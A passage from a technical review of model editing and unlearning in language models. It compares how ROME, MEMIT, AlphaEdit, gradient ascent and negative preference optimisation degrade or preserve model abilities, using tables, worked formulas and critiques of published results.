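|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, ROME | 57.41 | 0.46 | 12.64 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-13B, MEMIT | 32.59 | 0.00 | 12.64 | 0.00 |
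| Llama-2-13B, AlphaEdit | 37.66 | 28.05 | 12.64 | 2.42 |
| Qwen3-14B, ROME | 68.49 | 0.08 | 11.72 | 0.00 |

Both models failed under ROME despite their extra parameters. This is compatible with the Pythia results, because a larger model can decline more slowly and still fail well before the end of a series of more than 1,000 edits. The two sets of experiments cover models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they do not show how many more edits a far larger model could take.

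### Why published limits differ

Some findings about MEMIT seem to conflict only because the studies used different numbers of edits. Li and colleagues found that it could preserve a model's abilities through hundreds of edits. Ren and colleagues scored it at zero after 1,000 edits, but its reliability was still 71% after 500. The muted models in the earlier study had received 10,000 edits. These results suggest that models of this size can take hundreds of one-at-a-time MEMIT edits, but not thousands.

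The exact breaking point is less certain than the table suggests. Ren and colleagues also tested the MEMIT-edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved facts added to its prompts. Reliability was 94% after 100 edits but zero after 500. This conflicts with the 71% in the table, because a model that still worked after 500 edits should not fail completely when its prompt contains relevant facts.

**Batch size.** An engineer can insert 1,000 facts through 1,000 separate updates or through ten batches of 100. MEMIT's formula includes all the new keys in a batch, but the standard version leaves out the keys from earlier batches, so later updates can disturb them. Fewer, larger batches might therefore allow more edits in total. Ren and colleagues edited one item at a time, which is a hard test for a method built for batches. But Gu and colleagues saw damage from single large batches, so batching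 has limits too.

The hyperparameters (settings chosen before editing) that work best for single edits can be the worse choice for a long series. AlphaEdit has one that penalises large changes to the weights, and Ren and colleagues tried it at 1 and at 10 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the weaker penalty, reliability on ZsRE was 86.55 for separate edits but 37.20 after the full series. With the stronger penalty, it was 64.95 for separate edits and 66.72 after the full series. On WikiData-counterfact, reliability after the full series was 0.00 with the weaker penalty and 19.79 with the stronger one.

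The same researchers could not get AlphaEdit to work for sequential editing on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Mistral-7B-Instruct, using either EasyEdit, a widely used editing toolkit, or the original code. With the stronger penalty, about half the edits succeeded on each model when made separately, but none or almost none did when made in sequence. The researchers tested only two penalties and kept AlphaEdit's other special setting fixed, so a wider search might still find a combination that works. AlphaEdit lasted through the full series of edits on Llama-2-13B, so it is probably not incompatible with the Llama-2 family in general.

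MEND's zeros are weak evidence about how its effects accumulate, because its edits to Llama-2-13B were failing even when made separately. Those separate edits had a reliability of 1.84, below the unedited model's 3.00, perhaps because the second network was poorly trained for that model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* provides better evidence. In that paper, 107 sequential MEND edits destroyed the fluency of Llama2-7b.

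Gupta and colleagues' repaired version of ROME still scored well on the edited prompts after 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, while ROME scored 2% after 50 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Gupta and colleagues checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, which a model can do even if it can no longer write a sensible reply. The models also differ, and the versions of the ROME code may differ too. Ren and colleagues warn about a related practice in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer while the model predicts the next one. Users can't supply those tokens, so such scores tend to be too optimistic.

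### Gradual decline and sudden failure

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's reliability fell from 84% at 200 edits to 69% at the final measurement. MEMIT's reliability stayed above 70% for 500 edits but was zero at the next measurement, so the drop could have come from one disabling edit or from a rapid decline over several hundred.

According to the survey by Hsueh and colleagues, an earlier study by Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), found both patterns. Forgetting was worse with methods that train a second network, such as MEND, than with methods that locate a fact and rewrite it, such as ROME and MEMIT.

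Either pattern could mean that the model has lost the earlier edits, its general abilities, or both. If Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had lost only its edits, its scores should have returned to roughly their starting values, 2.70 for reliability and 14.26 for locality. With ROME and MEMIT, both scores fell to zero. The edited models could no longer answer even the unrelated questions that the original got right, so they had lost much more than the new facts.

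WISE, which stores new facts in additional parameters, mostly failed to edit the model but left it working. After the full ZsRE series, its reliability on the same model was 2.84, but its locality was still 10.30. The edits had hardly taken effect even when the researchers made them one at a time, and the model could still answer most of the unrelated questions it had answered before. With AlphaEdit, the model kept most of the new facts but lost more of its old answers than it did with WISE. An engineer who checked only the new facts would prefer AlphaEdit and might not notice the damage.

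### Does unlearning follow the same course?

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method, with 1 to 10,000 training examples. The tests covered 13 models, from 1 billion to 123 billion parameters, and used facts from biology, economics, history and physics. In this set-up, ReLearn trains the model towards a replacement fact rather than simply erasing the old one, so both methods redirect the model's answer.

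The researchers measured how similar the models' internal representations remained to the originals, on a rescaled index where higher means more similar.

| Training examples | Similarity after AlphaEdit | Similarity after ReLearn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.958 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 0.852 | 0.861 |
| 100 | 0.801 | 0.566 |
| 1,000 | 0.714 | 0.576 |
| 10,000 | 0.714 | 0.692 |

AlphaEdit's effect grew fairly smoothly, while ReLearn's jumped between 10 and 100 examples. Luo and colleagues call the jump an abrupt phase transition, which is a strong term for five data points on a rescaled index, especially as the similarity partly recovers at 10,000 examples.

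Despite the internal jump, behaviour did not collapse to the same degree. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on unrelated subjects stayed near 63% with ReLearn and was also stable with AlphaEdit. Among errors in open-ended answers, editing more often altered related knowledge by mistake (35% against 15% for unlearning), while unlearning more often left the old fact in place (35% against 20% for editing).

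AlphaEdit's stability here is consistent with the losses that Ren and colleagues measured. The researchers generated many of the 10,000 training examples by paraphrasing questions and swapping names, so the examples contain fewer than 10,000 separate facts. It is also unclear how much the models learned. With 10 examples, AlphaEdit raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the updated subjects to 25%, compared with 16.7% for ReLearn, but guessing would also score 25% because each question had four options.

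## Why does a local change damage unrelated abilities?

An edit that changes the value for one key also shifts the values for overlapping keys. Over many edits these shifts add up, and later layers receive hidden states unlike those they received in training. The evidence for this general explanation is fairly good, but researchers disagree about which part of the shift causes the harm and whether a better method could avoid it.

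Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a single edit that made a model answer "yes" when asked whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams. Before the edit, the model had correctly answered that Steph Curry had only played for the Golden State Warriors. Afterwards it wrote that Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors, even though the standard score for unrelated facts was still perfect.

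### Questions that share a key

When two questions concern the same person, their keys can be identical. Later words cannot affect earlier tokens in a GPT model, so the key at the last token of "Maren Tilvik" is the same whether the next words are "was born in" or "writes novels in". The layer returns the new value in both cases. The covariance matrix C can't prevent this, because it protects only other keys. The engineer has to rely on the optimiser to find a value that changes Tilvik's birthplace without changing the language she writes in.

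Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, measured this effect in models whose knowledge they controlled completely. They built two artificial knowledge graphs, each with 200 entities and 50 relations. In the random graph, every pair of entities was equally likely to be connected. In the hub graph, a few entities had many connections and most had few, which is closer to real knowledge. The researchers trained models with GPT-2's design and 6, 12 or 24 layers to complete three-token statements of subject, relation and object. After the models had learned about 99% of the facts, the researchers used ROME to give subjects new objects and checked which other facts the models still recalled.

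| Graph | Layers | Same-subject facts kept | Same-relation facts kept | Update strength, same subject | Update strength, same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6 | 57.2% | 99.96% | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Random | 12 | 39.6% | 99.75% | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Random | 24 | 35.9% | 99.05% | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Hub | 6 | 47.6% | 99.86% | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Hub | 12 | 24.8% | 99.93% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Hub | 24 | 16.5% | 99.80% | 5.9 | 4.7 |

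Edits badly damaged recall of other facts about the edited subject, especially in the deeper models, but left almost all facts with the same relation and a different subject intact. If an engineer corrected Tilvik's birthplace in such a model, it might no longer name her publisher correctly but would still name other novelists' birthplaces correctly. A test that covers only neighbouring subjects, as CounterFact's does, could miss most of this damage.

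The last two columns show how strongly the update acted on the keys of each group. It acted more strongly on same-subject keys, as the overlap account predicts, but this difference can't explain the whole gap in survival between the groups. In the 24-layer model of the hub graph, the update acted only about 25% more strongly on same-subject keys, yet 16.5% of same-subject facts survived, compared with 99.8% of the others.

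### Which facts cause the widest side effects?

Takahashi and colleagues also found that, in the hub graph, edits to well-connected subjects reduced the model's accuracy the most. The rank correlation between a subject's number of connections and the loss of accuracy was 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94 in the three models, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match perfectly. In the random graph it was only 0.26 to 0.33. Part of the reason may be that a subject with more connections has more facts to lose.

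Edits that moved the subject's hidden state further tended to do more damage. In the hub graph, the correlation was 0.64 and 0.71 in the two smaller models, but near zero (−0.05) in the 24-layer model.

Among facts about the same subject, those with relations similar to the edited one were more likely to change. Editing Tilvik's birthplace would therefore be more likely to change the model's answer about where she lives than its answer about her favourite instrument. The researchers also report that the affected facts had answers in more crowded regions of the model's representation space, where a small shift can turn one answer into another. The differences in crowding were mostly small, and one of the six models showed the opposite pattern.

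A third measure was the ratio of how far the model's representation of the answer moved to how far its representation of the subject moved. This ratio was higher for affected facts in all six models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers calculated the ratio from the edit itself, and when a fact's answer changes, the answer's representation has usually moved a long way.

The experiments tested only ROME, and every entity and relation was a single token. They show how interference follows the structure of a model's knowledge in a simple case, but the percentages may differ in large models trained on ordinary text.

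### How small shifts add up

If every edit moves the value for an unrelated key by 0.01 in the same direction, 1,000 edits move it by 10. If the directions are random, the shifts partly cancel, so the total still grows with the number of edits but more slowly, reaching about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.3.

The updates can also become larger, because each one starts from a model that earlier edits have already altered. Gu, Zhang and colleagues measured the length of the vector that the optimiser produces for each edit. With MEMIT, the average was about 23 when they made the edits separately. When they made the edits in sequence, it grew far beyond 64, which they give as a typical length for internal vectors in a healthy model. A tighter limit on the length slowed this growth at first but did not stop it. The length also trended upward with ROME and AlphaEdit.

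This kind of growth is hard to avoid in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two random vectors there are almost always nearly at right angles, and the sum of two vectors at right angles is always longer than either one. For example, adding a vector of length 23 at right angles to one of length 64 gives a vector of length about 68.

This growth does not predict which method will fail first. ROME's vectors were the most stable of the three, but in Ren and colleagues' tests ROME failed after far fewer edits than MEMIT or AlphaEdit. The two teams used different models, so the comparison is rough. The size of an update also depends on the key and the denominator in ROME's formula, neither of which this measurement includes.

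### What the later layers receive

Once the model has added a changed value to a token's hidden state, every later layer works on the result.

Large additions can harm even the parts of the hidden state that they do not change directly. Most transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each component uses it. Suppose a hidden state is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If an edit adds 12 to the third number, the length rises to 13, and the rescaled state is about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The first two numbers, which carried information unrelated to the edit, have shrunk by more than half.

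Ren and colleagues looked for distortion in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, near the end of the model. They recorded hidden states for 100,000 text samples and calculated the principal directions, along which the hidden states vary most. Then they compared the ten strongest directions before and after editing. A score near 1 means the directions still align, and a score near 0 means they are almost at right angles. The table shows these scores alongside the paper's reliability results.

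| Sequential edits | ROME, alignment | ROME, reliability | AlphaEdit, alignment | AlphaEdit, reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 80% | 0.999 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.971 | 73% | 0.999 | 83% |
| 20 | 0.274 | 43% | 0.999 | 83% |
| 50 | 0.029 | 2% | 0.997 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0% | 0.994 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0% | 0.973 | 74% |
| Full set | 0.012 | 0% | 0.962 | 69% |

Alignment and reliability both collapsed between 10 and 50 edits with ROME, but declined slowly with AlphaEdit. This fits the idea that later layers fail when their inputs become unfamiliar, although it does not prove that the distorted inputs cause the failure.

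AlphaEdit also disturbed the weaker directions. Across the 200 strongest directions, rather than just the top ten, alignment fell to 0.067 after the full series of edits, but the model still gave 69% of the new answers. It could apparently tolerate a lot of distortion outside its strongest directions.

### Representation shattering

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) hypothesizes that editing a fact harms recall and inference by distorting the model's representations of other entities as well as the edited one. The researchers observed this distortion when they edited individual facts in a transformer trained on a synthetic knowledge graph. The model became worse at recalling facts it had learned and at inferring facts it had not seen. They also found supporting evidence in pretrained Llama and Mamba models. Mamba is not a transformer, so the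 problem is probably not specific to attention.

A local edit might damage inference, as in this invented example. Suppose a model arranges four novelists along a line in order of birth and uses their positions to work out who is older. An edit to the birth year of one of them, Tilvik, moves her along the line and also moves two of the others. The model may now be wrong about which of those two is older, even though nobody edited either of them and no sentence in the training data compared them.

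Overlap explains why the value for another entity moves, but shattering helps explain why even a modest movement can spoil many answers at once. The model may rely on how entities are arranged relative to each other, and not only on each one separately. Ren and colleagues describe the distortion as strongly correlated with lost performance, but this correlation does not show how much of the loss the distortion causes.

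### Small changes in weak directions

Ren and colleagues argue instead that an edit does the most harm along directions in which hidden states normally vary very little. A change that is small in absolute terms can be very large relative to the normal variation along such a direction.

They measure this with the ratio

R = √n|c| / σ

- n is the number of hidden states in the sample.
- c is the change that the edit makes along one principal direction.
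- σ is the singular value for that direction, which is large if the hidden states vary a lot along it.

The typical size of a hidden state along the direction is σ/√n, so R is the change divided by the typical size. If n is 10,000 and c is 0.01, then R along a strong direction with σ = 500 is 100 × 0.01 / 500 = 0.002, which is negligible. Along a weak direction with σ = 0.01, R is 100 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 100, so the same change is a hundred times the typical size.

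The account rests on three assumptions. The first is "dimensional collapse", meaning that hidden states vary very little along some directions. The second is that one edit changes the hidden states only slightly, so a linear approximation is good enough. The third is that the principal directions stay roughly fixed over a short series of edits. If the edits also keep pushing the same way along a direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits, which Ren and colleagues call a worst case.

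Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has some very weak directions. At layer 5, the largest singular value is 194 and the smallest is 0.0000034. But "collapse" is a strong word for most of the measured layers. By one measure of effective rank, the hidden states use about 79% of their 4,096 dimensions at layer 5, though only 25% at layer 31.

The formula shows that equal changes are relatively larger along weak directions, but not whether those directions matter. If later layers hardly use a direction, even a change a hundred times the direction's normal size may not affect the answer. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a large R indicates structural risk but does not by itself imply that the model will fail.

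### Does the ratio predict failure?

Ren and colleagues treat a direction as substantially distorted when R is above 1, meaning that the change is larger than the direction's normal size. The next table shows how many of the 4,096 directions at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had R above 1 after a single edit, and how well each method worked by the end of the full ZsRE series.

| Method | Directions with R above 1 after one edit | Reliability after the full series |
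|---|---|---|
| ROME | 4,095 (99.98%) | 0% |
| MEMIT | 4,095 (99.98%) | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 4,095 (99.98%) | 69% |
| MEND | 1 (0.02%) | 0% |

The threshold cannot predict collapse. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit crossed it in almost every direction at this layer and most others measured, but AlphaEdit kept working. MEND crossed it in only one direction at this layer, yet failed within ten edits. The model could also still answer ordinary questions after one ROME edit, when nearly all its directions were distorted by this measure.

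Averages of R are also misleading. At layer 5, the mean across 4,096 directions was 339 after one ROME edit, but a single direction with a value of 1.38 million contributed 337 of that. The others averaged only about 2. The singular value behind that extreme is about 57 million times smaller than the largest singular value, so it could be a rounding error if the researchers used ordinary 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits.

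Other figures also suggest a problem with the measurement. The average change in the hidden states at layer 30 was 9.00 for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and the three averages also matched to two decimal places at layers 10, 15, 20 and 25. The methods calculate different updates, so their changes should not be this similar. One possible cause is that the hidden states before and after the edit came from different texts. Hidden states from two unrelated texts typically differ by about 1.4 times the normal size along any direction, which would push R above 1 almost everywhere, whichever method made the edit. The published figures aren't enough to determine whether this happened.

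The alignment scores for weaker directions are erratic too. With AlphaEdit, the score for the top 2,000 directions was 0.003 after one edit, 0.940 after two, 0.936 after three and 0.002 after four. A second edit would not normally repair the distortion from the first, so something besides the edits probably affected the result. The top-ten scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not fluctuate like this, but those for Llama-2-13B with ROME fell to 0.008 after eight edits and returned to 0.992 after ten.

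### Correlation with performance

Ren and colleagues also tested whether R rises as performance falls during a series of edits. For each point in the series, they took the median R in each edited layer and averaged these medians. They calculated the rank correlation between this average and each of the four performance measures. A value of −1 would mean that performance always fell when R rose. An asterisk marks results with a p-value below 0.05.

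| Measure | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | −0.86* | −0.96* | −0.77* | −0.20 |
| Generalization | −0.86* | −0.42 | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| Locality | −0.91* | −0.73* | −0.49 | 0.03 |
| Portability | −0.86* | −0.81* | −0.66 | 0.35 |

The correlations are strong for ROME and for most of MEMIT's measures, but absent for most of AlphaEdit's. The exception is that a higher R went with better generalization, the opposite of the expected direction, when the researchers combined the layers by their median (a correlation of 0.78). They suggest that AlphaEdit differs because it restricts its updates to directions meant to preserve existing knowledge.

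Even the strong correlations are limited evidence. The p-values imply that each was calculated from only nine points in the series. R and the damage also both increase as edits accumulate, so almost anything that grows with the number of edits would correlate with the damage. A better test would compare models with the same number of edits and see whether those with a higher R performed worse.

Ren and colleagues present their framework as a falsifiable hypothesis, not a conclusive theory. They also say their findings don't justify rejecting parameter editing altogether, because it may still work under careful constraints or with better regularisation.

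### Can a least-squares edit isolate its target?

Gu, Zhang and colleagues argue that least-squares methods, which include ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, cannot in general change one fact without disturbing others. They write the update as

ΔW = UVᵀ

When a weight change is written as UVᵀ, the columns of V determine which inputs have their outputs changed, and the columns of U determine what those changes are. For an input z whose output should stay the same, the unwanted change is U(Vᵀz), and its length is at most ‖U‖ × ‖Vᵀz‖. This change is guaranteed to be zero only when z is at right angles to every column of V, which is unlikely for inputs from ordinary text.

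The argument assumes that the edit changes only one linear layer. It also assumes that the inputs to protect and the inputs to edit are separate sets of directions, and that keys behave like random vectors, which almost never point the same way.

The argument is sound in the simple case where the protected keys span the whole space. Every possible key is then a combination of them, so an update that leaves their values unchanged leaves every value unchanged and can't insert a new fact. Gu, Zhang and colleagues report that the protected keys nearly span the space in the layers that AlphaEdit changes, leaving only 10 to 43 of 14,336 dimensions free. However, their appendix is inconsistent, because it also describes the free space as nearly full. AlphaEdit's results suggest that a method can also use directions that ordinary text uses only slightly.

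The paper's more general proof, which adds a penalty for disturbing protected facts, has a flaw. Its conclusion is that the edit and the penalty are compatible only if every protected key points along the edited key. But the penalty pushes the protected values W'k towards zero, when it should keep them close to their original values, Wk. With a penalty on the difference between W'k and Wk, one matrix can make the edit and preserve the protected values whenever the edited key is not a linear combination of the protected keys. For example, if the edited key is (1, 0) and the only protected key is (0, 1), changing only the first column of W makes the edit without affecting the protected value.

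The researchers tested the theory in three ways, mostly with Llama 2 7B and ZsRE. One test measured the growing vectors described above. In another, they removed the part of ROME's search that discourages changes to how the model describes the subject. Edit success barely changed, from 96.22% to 96.20%, and locality fell from 98.39% to 98.28%. They conclude that this safeguard does little in a single edit, and that standard scores may be too coarse to detect interference.

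The third test added a penalty to protect five randomly chosen entities. Strengthening the penalty raised the number of steps ROME's search needed from 21 to 371, and at the strongest settings the search did not finish within 1,000 steps. This penalty therefore conflicts with ROME's search, but other ways of protecting five entities might not conflict with an edit, since five keys occupy a tiny part of the key space.

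Gu, Zhang and colleagues also looked for instability that ordinary tests miss. They asked each question in six wordings, collected five answers to each, and measured how widely the answers varied in meaning. After single edits with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, this variation increased by 12% to 86% in every combination they tested.

These results are better evidence that the edited fact is unstable than that unrelated abilities are damaged, because the rewordings are all about the same fact. The variation also rose by 16% to 79% with IKE, which puts examples in the prompt without changing the weights, so greater variation does not require a weight change.

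### Which explanations compete?

Overlap, accumulation, unfamiliar inputs and shattering are compatible explanations because they describe different stages of one process. An update shifts the values for overlapping keys, and repeated updates enlarge the shifts. Later layers then receive distorted hidden states, in which entities are no longer arranged as they were. The mismatched keys in ROME's original code also fit this account, because they made a single update so large that the damage appeared immediately.

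Ren and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to changes that are large relative to a weak direction's normal size. A simpler explanation is that changes to the strongest directions matter most. AlphaEdit's results favour the simpler explanation, because the model still worked after losing many weaker directions but keeping its ten strongest. Restoring the original hidden states along only the weak directions could test the two explanations more clearly. If the model's abilities returned, Ren and colleagues would probably be right.

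Researchers also disagree about whether the damage is inevitable. The least-squares argument supports only the claim that exact isolation is impossible when the protected keys fill the space. It does not establish how large the remaining interference must be. In practice, that depends heavily on the editing method, as the gap between MEMIT and AlphaEdit in long series of edits shows.

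## Why does unlearning produce gibberish or invented answers?

The most common unlearning methods train a model to make its old answers less likely, without training it to give new ones. Its new output depends on which other answers were already likely and on how badly the training damages the weights that produce ordinary sentences. The model may paraphrase the old answer, invent a false one or repeat a single word.

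### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training uses gradient descent to make the correct next tokens more probable. Gradient ascent makes those tokens less probable on the forget set, in the hope of roughly undoing the original training. Lizzo and Heck trace its use for unlearning in language models to work by Jang and colleagues in 2023, and many later methods build on it.

If p is the probability that the model gives to the old answer, the engineer minimises

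L = log p

averaged over the forget set. This loss has no lowest value, because log p keeps falling without limit as p approaches zero.

Gradient ascent doesn't slow down as it succeeds. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the old one a score s, which becomes the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The gradient of log p with respect to s is 1 − p. In ordinary training p rises towards 1, so the gradient shrinks and the training settles. In gradient ascent p falls towards 0, so the gradient approaches 1. With a step size of 0.1, another 100 steps can push s from −10 to −20. No user would notice the resulting drop in probability from about 0.00005 to 0.000000002, but the weights keep changing throughout those steps without slowing down.

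In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) blame this runaway movement for "catastrophic collapse", a rapid loss of the model's general abilities during unlearning.

### Where the probability goes

A model's probabilities for the next token add up to one, so the probability that an old answer loses must go to other tokens. Suppose a model is given "Maren Tilvik was born in" and the engineer wants it to forget the answer, Tartu. The table shows how one step of gradient ascent, with a step size of 1, would change the scores that determine these probabilities if it could adjust each score directly.

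| Next token | Probability | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Tartu | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Estonia | 0.12 | +0.12 |
| Riga | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| All others together | 0.03 | Very small for each |

The score for Tartu falls by 1 − p, and every other score rises by that token's own probability. The most likely alternative therefore gains the most, and it gains faster as its probability grows. After enough steps the model would answer "Estonia", which still reveals the country. If Riga had started as the most likely alternative, the model would have given a false answer instead. The engineer chose neither outcome, because the loss specifies only the answer to avoid.

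Nonsense never gets the highest score in this calculation, so it must have another cause. An engineer can't adjust the score of each answer separately in a real model, because all the scores come from weights that the model also uses for every other text. Continued gradient ascent eventually distorts those weights. The loss also covers the whole answer, including words such as "was", "born" and "in", so gradient ascent makes an ordinary English sentence less likely as well as the name of the city.

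*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* reports measurements that fit this two-stage account. The researchers used gradient ascent to make a model forget 10% of the authors in TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious biographies. The original model's other likely answers became more probable at first, then less probable as the model degraded. At the end, when asked about one author's parents, a mechanic and a florist, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model repeated the word "always" hundreds of times.

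### Gradient ascent on TOFU

TOFU has 20 questions and answers for each of its 200 authors. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all of them, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. They measured success by comparing the unlearned model with one trained only on the remaining authors. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, because the difference between the two models was then not statistically significant.

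When the model had to forget two authors, gradient ascent worked best at the sixth training step and then became drastically worse. Adding a retain loss, which trains the model on the remaining authors at the same time, did not prevent the decline. With 10 or 20 authors, neither version ever reached the 0.05 threshold. In the ten-author test, plain gradient ascent also quickly drove the model's general ability score to zero, and the model's answers turned to gibberish.

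Zhang and colleagues found that the best moment to stop unlearning varied from case to case without any clear pattern, so engineers could not choose it in advance.

### How negative preference optimisation slows the process

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) in 2024 as a replacement for the gradient-ascent loss. They started from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. For each answer, the method calculates the ratio

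r = current probability / original probability

and minimises

−(1/β) log σ(β log r₁ − β log r₂)

- r₁ is the ratio for the preferred answer, and r₂ is the ratio for the rejected one.
- σ is the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).
- β is a positive number that the engineer chooses.

A forget set supplies answers to reject but none to prefer. Dropping the preferred answer and doubling the constant in front gives the NPO loss:

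L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

The two forms are equal because σ(−β log r) = 1/(1 + r^β). This loss can't fall below zero, whereas the gradient ascent loss has no lower bound.

The slowing effect appears in the gradient. The original probability is fixed, so log r and log p differ only by a constant and have the same gradient. Differentiating the NPO loss with respect to log r gives (2/β) × βr^β/(1 + r^β). NPO's gradient is therefore the gradient-ascent term multiplied by

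2r^β / (1 + r^β)

| r | Multiplier when β = 0.1 | Multiplier when β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.00002 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 | 0.0000000002 |

At the start r is 1, and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As the old answer becomes less probable, the multiplier shrinks and the steps get smaller. A moderate drop in each token's probability can bring r down to 10⁻¹⁰, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 20-token answer reaches that value when each token falls to about a third of its original probability.

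How soon training slows depends heavily on β. With β = 1, training almost stops once the answer is a few orders of magnitude less likely. As β approaches zero, r^β approaches 1 for any r, and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

The multiplier never reaches zero, so NPO slows the movement but doesn't stop it. Consider a simplified calculation with β = 0.1, in which log p is a single number that each step lowers by 0.1 times the multiplier. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered log p by 100 and NPO has lowered it by about 29. After 10,000 steps, the figures are 1,000 and about 53.

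Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a simple one-layer model. Under gradient ascent, the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO it grows only with the logarithm of that number. The proof requires that the forget set has no more examples than the inputs have dimensions, and that the examples are nearly unrelated. Biographies of novelists closely resemble each other, and a language model has many layers, so the theorem explains why NPO should be gentler but does not guarantee that a language model will keep working.

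### What NPO achieved on TOFU

In the 2024 experiments, only NPO and its variants passed the 0.05 threshold when the model had to forget ten authors. With 20 authors, only NPO with a retain loss passed while preserving most of the model's general ability. This combination also passed with 40 and 60 authors. With 100, its score fell to around 0.001, but giving the retain loss five times its usual weight brought the score back above the threshold. An even larger weight worked for 180 of the 200 authors.

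The retain loss improved forgetting as well as general ability, which surprised the researchers. They suspect the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. But putting too much weight on the retain loss made forgetting worse again.

NPO with a retain loss typically produced a fluent sentence with the wrong details. Zhang and colleagues consider this a good result because they share *TULIP*'s aim of a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. Training the model to say "I don't know" instead also made it give similar replies to common-sense questions.

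Later results favour NPO less clearly. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* compares NPO with gradient ascent on newer models, using a retain loss for both. The next table shows a combined score for general ability and fluency, where higher is better.

| Authors forgotten | Model | Original | Gradient ascent with retain loss | NPO with retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
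| 10 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 10 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 20 | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 20 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 20 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

NPO damaged the two larger models much less than gradient ascent did when they had to forget 20 authors. When the models had to forget 10, NPO preserved no more ability than gradient ascent, although it scored better on forgetting in all three models. NPO's advantage therefore depends on the model and on how much is being removed.

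### Fluent answers that still contain the fact

After NPO, a model can also still state the knowledge it was trained to forget. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives the example of an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. In the training data, she writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered, "She mainly writes in English." Yet the standard measure of the old answer's probability had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, which suggested that the model had forgotten the fact.

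The researchers call the cause the "squeezing effect". Lowering the probability of one sentence squeezes probability into other sentences that the model already favoured, many of which have the same meaning as the original. The same thing happened to Tartu and Estonia in the calculation above, but here it happens to whole sentences.

English is an easy guess for a novelist's language, so this one answer proves little. For a broader test, the researchers collected many alternative answers from the original model and sorted them into likely, less likely and unlikely groups. A second language model then judged how close each group was in meaning to the old answers. The likely group was the closest. The model's answers after NPO were only slightly further away, and closer than the less likely group. A model retrained without the forgotten authors gave answers much further from the old ones.

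The retrained model can also produce similar answers by chance, so it should have produced about as many of them if chance were the only cause. The tracked probabilities also suggest that chance was not the only cause, since NPO raised the probability of the likely alternatives and kept it high throughout training. Gradient ascent raised this probability too, but only until it ruined the model.

These findings are consistent with the false answers that Zhang and colleagues saw. Probability can easily move to a paraphrase of the correct answer when there are many natural ones, but if the likely alternatives are other cities or dates, the model will more often say something false. Slower training makes either outcome more readable than gibberish, but it does not determine which one the user gets. The paper's remedy is to lower the probability of the model's most likely alternatives as well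 as the old answer.

### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge, took a different approach. Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), ignores the model's answers during training and changes its hidden states. It has two losses:

Forget loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over tokens in the forget set

Retain loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over tokens in the retain set

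- h is the hidden state of a token at one chosen layer in the model during training.
- h₀ is the hidden state of the same token in the original model.
- u is a random vector of length 1, which the engineer draws once and then keeps fixed.
- c is a number that sets how long the target vector should be.

The training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α sets how strongly training preserves the model's behaviour on harmless text. It changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

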